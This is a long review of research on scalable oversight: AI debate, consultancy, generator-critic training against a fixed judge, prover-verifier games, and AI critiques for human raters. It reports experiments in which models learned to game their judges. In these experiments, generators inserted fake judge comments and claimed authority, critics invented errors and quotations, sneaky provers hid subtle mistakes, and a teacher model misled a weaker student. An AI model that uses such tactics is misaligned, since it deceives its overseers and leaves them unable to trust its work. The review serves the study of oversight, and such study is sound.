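Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. ChatGPT's users give this kind of feedback when they rate its answers. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but if it is right, using independent raters should reduce sycophancy.

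None of these experiments compared a fixed judge with one that developers keep updating. In the 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues predict that debate will hold up better than updated reward models as AI improves.

A developer who knows about a particular bias can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement, which the model may learn to evade. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests should catch the same failure if it recurs, but they don't cover errors that nobody has noticed yet.

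## Optimising opposed debaters against a fixed judge

An opponent limits what an AI can gain by fooling its judge. A consultant can defend the fuel answer unchallenged with one atmospheric quotation, but in a debate the opponent can quote the passage about the full fuel gauge. However, the opponent is also learning about the judge and may find tricks of its own. To see which effect is stronger, researchers have made debaters steadily more persuasive to a fixed judge.

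### Choosing the argument the judge will like

Khan and colleagues used the story test from Michael and colleagues, in which only the debaters can read the story. They made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by having a language model write up to 32 versions of the argument for each turn and a preference model pick one. The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, also the main AI judge. It hadn't read the story, so it couldn't check arguments against the facts and could only predict what would persuade a judge who hadn't read it either.

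In one debate, a debater had to argue that a story's narrator did not admire a man posing as an alien. The preference model estimated the debater's chance of winning with each version of the argument, set against a stock reply from the other side. One version scored 95.4% and another 99.98%, so the debater used the second.

The team measured persuasiveness with a tournament between 20 debaters, built from GPT and Claude models with different amounts of selection or revision. Each debater got an overall Elo rating, plus separate ratings for defending correct answers (C) and incorrect ones (I). The Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used for overseers converts the gap between the honest side's C and the dishonest side's I into the honest side's chance of winning.

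When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is the chance that the copy arguing for the correct answer wins. Suppose a debater's rating is 60 when it argues for the correct answer (C) and 0 when it argues for the incorrect one (I). The judge will then be right 59% of the time. If selection raises C to 180 and I to 40, the debater is better at arguing for the incorrect answer, but judge accuracy rises to 69% because the debater has improved more at arguing for the correct one.

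Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters had a larger gap between C and I, and that judge accuracy rose with the overall rating when copies of the same model debated each other on 400 new questions. Developers can compute the overall rating without an answer key, so they could in principle raise it on questions that nobody can answer.

Stronger consultants had the opposite effect. As selection made them more persuasive, they improved more at defending false answers than true ones, and judge accuracy fell. The table gives judge accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo arguing with the best of 16 versions:

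| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right. The consultant defended the true answer half the time, so judge accuracy in consultancy is 50% plus half the truth advantage. The truth advantage was therefore about 8 points in consultancy and 52 in debate for the AI judge that could not read the story, and about 56 and 76 for human judges.

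Accuracy in consultancy falls partly because a judge that always agrees with the consultant is right exactly half the time, so accuracy must approach 50% as the consultant gets closer to persuading the judge every time. The AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Debate can't fail in this way because two opposing debaters can't both win, although the dishonest debater could still win most of the time.

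Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants improved more at lying than at arguing truthfully because developers had trained the models to be honest, so their false arguments started out worse and had more room to improve. The debaters came from the same models and had the same room to improve, yet the honest side gained more in debate. This is the study's best evidence that an opponent changes who benefits from a better judge model.

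### Evidence the judge could trust

The honest side's gains depended on the certified quotations. The AI judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy when it saw only the arguments, and it was more accurate with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. So the free-form arguments helped the dishonest side on balance. Khan and colleagues expect that, without a trusted source, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

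An earlier experiment tested debate on ten standard question sets, with a judge that could see everything the debaters saw. GPT-4 judging GPT-4 debaters did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of the ten.

In a further test, the researchers made the debaters' preference model a poorer match for the judge by replacing it with GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions. GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge. Judge accuracy then rose less as debaters chose from more versions of their arguments. This fits the hopeful view, which predicts more accurate verdicts when the preference model matches the judge more closely. But GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in a certain position, so it may just have been bad at picking arguments.

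Khan and colleagues also tested whether people judge more accurately when the debaters are stronger. They gave human judges debates by two weaker models, which AI judges had rated 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main debater. People were clearly less accurate with both weaker models than with the main debater, but about equally accurate with the two, despite the 139-point gap between them. People and AI judges may find different things persuasive, but the questions also differed between experiments, and three skill levels are too few to show much of a trend.

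In debates, human judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right. Pooling up to six verdicts per question, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

### Training debaters on the judge's confidence

Training can change the arguments a model writes, while selection can only pick from those it already writes. An early attempt to train debaters, by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic in 2023, did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first success a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

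"Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy" describes training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, first fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without that tuning, the judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The debate then continued from each one, and the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the continuations, became the speech's reward, r. Training pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

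1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge is 70% confident after the first speech and 50% confident after the second, the target is 80%. If the judge is 52% confident after the first and 50% after the second, the target is only about 53%, so the model learns little from pairs of speeches that persuade the judge about equally well.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before this stage of training. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded the debater for being right or trained the judge on its debates. The judge sided with a consultant trained in the same way about half the time, up from 36% before training, but judge accuracy showed no trend.

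They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, to find out what the opponent contributed. Each figure is an average over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's speeches | 68% |
| Each side's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides' speeches together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

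Most of debate's lead comes from hearing a case for each answer. Letting the sides respond to each other added only about two points, and judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could respond. Rebuttal is central to the argument by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so debate's lead is weak support for their mechanism.

The opponent seems to have mattered more during training. By the end, the debater was quoting 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant was quoting fewer, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Unsupported claims probably look bad when an opponent presents evidence, and a consultant has no opponent.

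The researchers then gave the same speeches to a different judge, GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. So it seems that the consultant learned the quirks of the judge it trained on, while the debater learned to persuade judges more generally. The debater may have learned some general tricks, but the extra quotations suggest that much of what it learned was useful.

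### A generator and a critic

In these story debates, the judge lacks information but may reason as well as the debaters. The 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tests a judge that can see the whole problem but is less able to solve it. One model acts as both the generator, which solves a hard maths problem, and the critic, which reads the solution and argues against it. It reasons privately before writing in either role. The judge, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides whether the generator's final answer is right. Training does not change the judge.

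The judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes for the generator give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this setup with a generator trained alone on the same judge's votes and with one rewarded only for correct answers. The latter shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

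The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

To measure how well the judge resisted manipulation, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

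Here TP counts right answers that the judge accepts, FN right answers that it rejects, FP wrong answers that it accepts, and TN wrong answers that it rejects. In an invented example with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the MCC falls whichever player learns to fool the judge:

| Stage | TP | FN | FP | TN | Share accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 72% | 0.61 |
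| Generator fools the judge | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Critic fools the judge | 20 | 50 | 2 | 28 | 22% | 0.24 |

The generator trained alone soon began to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising, while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. When the generator was trained with a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

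At their best, the generators reached these accuracies on new problems:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's votes and perfect feedback. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better than training alone at 99.87%, but they say this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The two-point gain is small, and the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

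Part of the stability might come from slower learning, which could have delayed hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added the critic, and only half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems. But both players seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held after that. The researchers also saw no sign of the cycle that worried Irving and colleagues, in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies, although they compared each player only with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent.

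### What each player learned about the judge

When the generator trained alone, it learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also claimed authority, skipped steps and declared problems to be flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

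With a critic present, the generator didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example over whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told only to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Training rewarded it only for votes against the generator, which overrode the instruction.

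A smaller experiment suggests why models learn to exploit a judge so easily. The researchers trained on only 20% of the problems. A model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on, but this gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If so, an AI can learn its judge's weaknesses from a few examples and use them on any problem, even one whose solution it has not learned.

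Training the generator with a judge that picked the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, as did making the generator write its solution in short numbered steps.

### Keeping the critic from winning on length

In early tests without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues now think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

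The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. The results were similar at all three limits. The peak figure for debate pools these runs with one that used a different prompt. At 150 words, the critic already used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy held up.

The limit helps the judge by making the critic less persuasive, but it also makes the critic worse at explaining. A subtle mistake in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, so an honest critic that finds one may have to leave out the part that would let the judge check it.

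Khan and colleagues had found the same bias. Debaters in their tournament gained Elo when asked for 200 or 300 words instead of 100, so the researchers rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They also gave consultants twice as many words per turn as each debater, so that the judge read equally long transcripts in both formats. Because the AI judge favoured certain positions, they had it judge every transcript twice, the second time with the debaters in the opposite order. In a quarter of cases, the judge was over 98% confident even though swapping the answers had reversed its verdict.

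### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems by itself. The generator trained alone hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic helped more. With that extra turn, accuracy under the weak judge was nearly the same as under the normal judge with a critic alone. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge in early tests.

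This is what debate is supposed to do, since the weaker judge relied more on the debaters. It seems to conflict with *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found that debate improves on consultancy only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. But Elasky and colleagues used models they hadn't trained on the judge's verdicts, and Kenton's weak judge may still have been above the threshold.

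Against the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. When the generator could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic. Neither player argued honestly, but allowing the reply still made the judge focus more on the mathematics and improved the first solution.

The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did so, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently the easiest way to win votes. They also told a critic facing the weak judge to mislead it. Training did not correct this critic, which kept inventing arithmetic errors, but the generator's accuracy still rose about as much as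 with an ordinary critic.

This doesn't show that debate would remove a hidden goal, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to abandon than something a model has learned. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test.

### Knowing the truth and getting a judge to accept it

Winning votes is a different skill from helping a judge reach the right verdict. To test the second skill, Kenton and colleagues stopped training the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. In one version, the critic acted as a judge, earned a reward for classifying solutions correctly, and learned to do this well. It improved only slowly in the other version, where it earned a reward when the fixed judge reached the right verdict and so had to support good solutions as well as expose bad ones.

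So the critic could learn to recognise a wrong solution but had trouble persuading the judge that it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. If the second explanation is right, a better model of the judge wouldn't help the critic much, because there may be no short explanation that changes the verdict.

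### Why another experiment produced bad critics

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on maths problems with a weaker AI judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

A generator can improve even while its critic misleads the judge, because training depends on how the generator's solutions score relative to each other. Suppose the critic's objections are so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones (invented figures). The judge wrongly rejects 80% of right solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so the generator still learns to produce them. The generator could stop improving if the critic got both figures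 down to about 2%, because the judge's votes would no longer favour right solutions.

The problems in the experiment by Wells and colleagues were easier. Their starting model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of them, and the judge could already tell most right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave it room to improve. A critic that mostly meets right solutions has few real mistakes to report, but it earns a reward only when the judge votes against the generator, so it has a strong incentive to invent mistakes. In the DeepMind experiment, the generator got at least a quarter of new problems wrong throughout, so the critic could often win by reporting a real error. The DeepMind model was also more capable and may have been better at finding errors.

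But harder problems and a stronger model were not enough by themselves, since the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit. The limits on the players therefore probably explain much of the difference between the two results, but this is a guess because neither team tried the other's set-up.

### Whether the critic needs to be trained

In a 2026 report on selection as a substitute for training, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, wanted to find out which part of the game is responsible for the results without paying for a training run. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged and scored every combination. The team could then work out what would happen if the generator, the critic or both chose their most effective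 options, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

An invented example with two solutions shows how this works. The figures are the judge's confidence that each solution is right:

| What the judge reads | Right solution | Wrong solution | Generator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 80% | 90% | Wrong |
| Solution and a typical critique | 70% | 40% | Right |
| Solution and the most damaging critique | 55% | 20% | Right |

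A typical critique is enough to make the generator choose the right solution. The most damaging critique lowers the judge's confidence in both solutions but doesn't change which one the judge favours.

The tests covered 28 problems in programming, formal mathematical proof and visual puzzles. When the generator chose solutions to win the judge's approval and there was no critic, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles but fell on the programming problems, even though the judge approved its choices more often. Adding a critic usually raised accuracy, but choosing the critic's most damaging objections made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, and choosing the best rebuttal again added almost nothing.

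In programming and puzzles, debate did better than a generator given an equivalent number of tokens to think, so longer transcripts didn't explain the benefit. In formal proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator, because in their preliminary tests a critic they hadn't trained did no better than no critic. The two methods may differ because selection works on one problem at a time. A generator in training can learn over many problems what a fixed critic never notices, and use it everywhere, but a critic that is also learning can start to notice these tricks. The 50 solutions from an untrained model contain few of them.

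Arcadia's test was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from a better critic. It used few problems, and its estimates became noisier as the critic became more selective. Its critics had no private space to think, so they sometimes announced several flaws, withdrew them, and only then found a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them. The researchers say that critic training might matter only once the generator has learned to beat an untrained critic.

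### What people might do differently

Every training experiment here used an AI judge. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to human judgment by tuning their judge on people's verdicts. Khan and colleagues used human judges, but their debaters selected arguments that another AI predicted would work and never learned from the human verdicts.

Some tricks that worked on AI judges would probably fail with people. A person would likely become suspicious of a maths solution that includes an announcement that the judge is convinced. Other tricks may carry over. Long and jargon-heavy speeches moved human verdicts in the detective debates, and in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after training had made those answers more convincing. A critic trained on people's votes could learn to make a sound solution seem doubtful, and people who can't check the solution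 may be especially prone to doubt it. The word limits that balanced the game for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite might be too loose or too tight for a person.

Kenton and colleagues argue that an AI judge may still be the realistic case, because a developer could use its previous model to train the next one. Their judge and debaters also came from the same model family and probably shared many habits, which may not be true of a person judging a much more capable AI.

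All the training experiments also used tasks with known answers, although the answers played no part in the debate rewards. The researchers used these answers to tell that the baseline was hacking its judge and that their word limits worked. In a dispute over whether a safety plan is adequate, developers would have no known answers to check against. A critic that won nearly every debate would be an obvious warning, but if both players became equally good at misleading the judge, the win rate could stay near a half and give no sign of the problem.

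Developers could test part of this before they train on human verdicts. They could show people solutions known to be correct, alongside objections from either a trained or an untrained critic, and count how often each critic's objections lead people to reject a correct solution. None of these papers reports doing this.

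## Explanations and critiques written for a weaker checker

The debate experiments rewarded AI systems for winning, and any help the judge received was a by-product. Other researchers have tried to build systems that help a weaker judge directly, by explaining facts it doesn't know, writing solutions it can follow or pointing out flaws it would miss. If a more accurate model of the judge can make an AI more useful to an overseer, the effect should appear in these experiments.

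### A teacher that predicts its student

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a larger language model, the teacher, help a smaller one, the student. The main test used yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The teacher could supply facts (strawberries grow close to the ground) but not the answer, and it could explain only a limited share of the questions. The student answered the rest using its own reasoning.

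The teacher therefore had to predict where an explanation would help. It saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without explanations. For each new question, it then estimated how confident the student would be in the right answer in each case:

expected utility = confidence with the explanation − confidence without it

Suppose a student is 80% confident in the right answer to one question, and an explanation would raise that to 85%. The expected utility of explaining is then 5 points. On a second question, an explanation would raise the student's confidence from 30% to 75%, a gain of 45 points, so the teacher should explain that one first. On a third, an explanation would lower the student's confidence from 70% to 40%. A teacher trying to help would not explain the third question, but one that wants the student to fail would explain it first.

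Saha and colleagues tested both kinds of teacher. The table shows the student's accuracy:

| Share of questions explained | Questions chosen at random | Highest expected utility first | Lowest expected utility first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 53.0% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 71.2% | 50.8% |
| All | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The well-meaning teacher raised the student's accuracy by up to 12.8 points, while the hostile one lowered it by 7.7, to about the level of guessing. Both teachers made the same kind of prediction about the student but used it to sort the questions in opposite orders. When they explained every question, the student reached the same accuracy with either teacher. So the hostile teacher seems to have done its damage by giving ordinary explanations on the questions where they would confuse the student.

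In a separate test, the researchers taught the teacher to lie by showing it false explanations, such as that strawberries grow high up on trees. The student then did up to about 3 points worse than with honest explanations, but still better than with none. In this experiment, choosing what to explain misled the student more effectively than saying false things.

The teacher in the table knew the right answers. When it had to rely on its own answers, choosing by expected utility gave only 62.3% accuracy at the 20% budget, about two points better than choosing at random. A much larger teacher, which was right more often, reached 66.2% without the answers, against 62.3% for random choice. A more accurate model of the student would also have helped. When the student reported its actual confidence with and without each explanation, accuracy at the 20% budget rose to 76.6%.

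Tailoring the wording mattered less than choosing the questions. Saha and colleagues showed the teacher explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes and asked it to write similar ones. One question was whether Narcan, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, would have prevented the singer Amy Winehouse's death. The student answered wrongly after an ordinary explanation that included her nationality and the drug's chemical name, but correctly after a tailored one that said only what Narcan does and that she died of alcohol poisoning. On average, though, tailoring added only 1.5 points at the 20% budget, and 2.4 with the larger teacher, which was not statistically significant.

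These students were small models that had to reason from the teacher's explanation whenever they got one. A person could ignore a teacher they distrusted, so the hostile teacher's success probably overstates the danger to a careful judge. It may be a fair estimate of the danger to a judge who has no other information.

### Solutions that a small checker can follow

An AI can also help a judge by making its own work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this using school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They measured legibility by how well people could tell right solutions from wrong ones in 45 seconds.

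Rewarding a model only for right answers made its solutions less legible. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People became slower and less accurate at checking them. The decline was steepest on problems the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

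The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful, which means writing right solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, which means writing wrong ones that convince it. The game runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, using the known answers to teach it which is which. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover.
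2. They stop training the verifier and train the prover against it, in both roles.
3. They start again with fresh copies of both models, and add the previous provers' solutions to the verifier's training set. The new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled the old one.

The prover's reward depends on how the verifier scores a solution compared with the average for similar attempts. A solution that scores below average gets a fixed penalty, whether or not its answer is correct. If a solution scores 1.5 above average, a helpful prover gains 1.5 if it is correct and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. A sneaky prover gains 1.5 if it is wrong and loses 1.5 if it is correct.

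The researchers tried another reward that prioritised having the right kind of answer over being convincing, and the game worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers' solutions quickly developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier could then learn to recognise a style instead of finding mistakes.

Within each round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, but this generally took longer in later rounds. The researchers also trained new attackers solely to fool the verifiers. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth as much computing power as the prover, no attacker succeeded after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. When it was pretrained with a thousandth as much, some attackers could still fool it until the fourth round.

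The deceptions also became subtler. In an early round, a wrong solution to a problem about selling lemonade included irrelevant details about the seller's relatives. In a later round, the problem involved two flatmates with 1,150 square feet to paint, using paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

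When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced gibberish. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a new model may be able to predict its judge unusually well when that judge is the model's previous version.

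### What legibility cost

The researchers tested whether solutions that a small verifier could check were also easier for people to check, using about 16,000 judgments that 75 contractors made under the 45-second limit. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could check them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only to get right answers, and the researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

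The accuracy lost by training for readability may be smaller than it looks. The prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, so making the text readable may have interfered with the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, which would mean that tricks learned against a small verifier also work on people. In this pilot study, ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. In the same pilot, the researchers tested provers rewarded only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary RLHF rewards approval. Retraining the verifier each round made it harder to fool, but people were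 no better at judging the solutions.

The game needs problems with known answers, and this study used only one kind, with fairly standard solutions. Results from other tasks are mixed. People were often unsure about the answers of the models that Wen and colleagues trained for correctness, which fits the idea of a tax. But a tidy layout doesn't make a solution easier to check if the model can use it to hide a mistake. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, short numbered steps sped up judge hacking, and the generator, unlike the helpful prover, was not penalized for convincing the judge of something false.

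### Critiques for human raters

An AI can point out flaws in someone else's work instead of making its own clearer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in answers, and some of the people were given critiques written by a model. Those with critiques found more flaws, including serious ones, and gave the answers lower ratings, while spending about the same time on each task. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

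The critic had learned from critiques by the same group of people, so its help was probably closer to a reminder to be careful than to an expert's opinion. This help is fairly safe, because the rater can usually see whether a flaw is real once the critic points it out. But the study also found signs that even large models may detect flaws that they can't or don't put into a critique, so when a critic reports no flaws, that is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

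*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

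The critics also invented bugs, which could lead a person to reject good code. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, mostly by throwing out the critic's bad objections. They could do this because a programmer can test a claim that a program fails on a certain input.

These critics also learned from human approval, through RLHF. People can prefer a critique that is wrong, so a critic could learn to report impressive bugs that are hard to rule out.

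### Showing the evidence or the verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety plans, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would make the rater pointless.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's help cause this. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by breaking each one into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

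The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

They then tried ten versions of the fact-checker as an assistant to the raters, each showing different parts of its work. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only the search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. With this help on the hard sentences, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. If the split between the AI and the raters stayed the same, the raters must have got about 85% of the 280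 sentences right, though the AI helping them did much worse by itself.

Evidence can help a rater even when the AI misreads it. For example, an AI might find a page stating that a bridge opened in 1932 and wrongly decide that it supports a sentence giving the date as 1923. A rater who sees only the quotation has to compare the dates, while one who also sees the verdict "accurate" and a fluent explanation may not read the quotation closely.

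As raters became more experienced, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. Experienced raters benefit less from the AI's findings and can be misled more by its mistakes. Developers would therefore need to keep measuring whether their assistance still helps.

The experiment also doesn't test an assistant that tries to mislead. The fact-checker wasn't rewarded for the raters' verdicts, so it had no incentive to leave out pages that contradicted its conclusion. Showing raters the evidence protects them from the AI's reasoning, but an assistant trained on their verdicts could still choose real quotations that support a false conclusion, much as the hostile teacher misled its student by choosing where to give ordinary explanations.

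### Checking that makes people more confident

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested whether raters who can look things up for themselves catch what the AI leaves out. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own view, then read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always (it was right 75% of the time).

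Half of them also got a checklist written by the same model. For a Lojban translation that depended on whether a word meant "cry" or "scream", the first step on the list was to look up both words, and the next was to look up the rest of the sentence.

The list didn't help. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, and both groups did slightly worse than if they had accepted every AI answer. The list made the first of two waves of participants significantly less accurate. Across the whole study, it made people less willing to accept the AI's right answers but no less willing to accept its wrong ones.

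After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Many reasoned that they had looked for a contradiction and found none. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Failing to find a mistake is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the AI is 75% likely to be right, and that their research would never contradict a correct answer. If the research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 94%. If it would expose one only 10% of the time, their confidence should rise to just 77%. Twenty minutes of reading about contract law probably puts a layperson much closer to the second case, though they may feel they have checked as thoroughly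 as in the first.

For the 12 questions that the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the checks the AI marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A better list might have helped more, but an AI that has made a mistake often can't locate the mistake, which makes it hard for the AI to suggest useful checks.

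### Deferring to the AI and beating it

The same researchers reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

A simpler explanation for the factual questions, suggested by the researchers, is that people answered the ones they knew themselves and accepted the model's answers to the others. In the transcripts, people who got the answer right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all, and the pattern held in a second set of data with a stronger model.

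A team of a person and a model can look good without the person checking any of the model's answers. In an invented example, a model is right about 70% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them. If the person answers those and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the team gets 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% right, but every mistake the model makes on the rest gets through. If the model improves to 95%, the team gets 96%, only one point more than the model alone.

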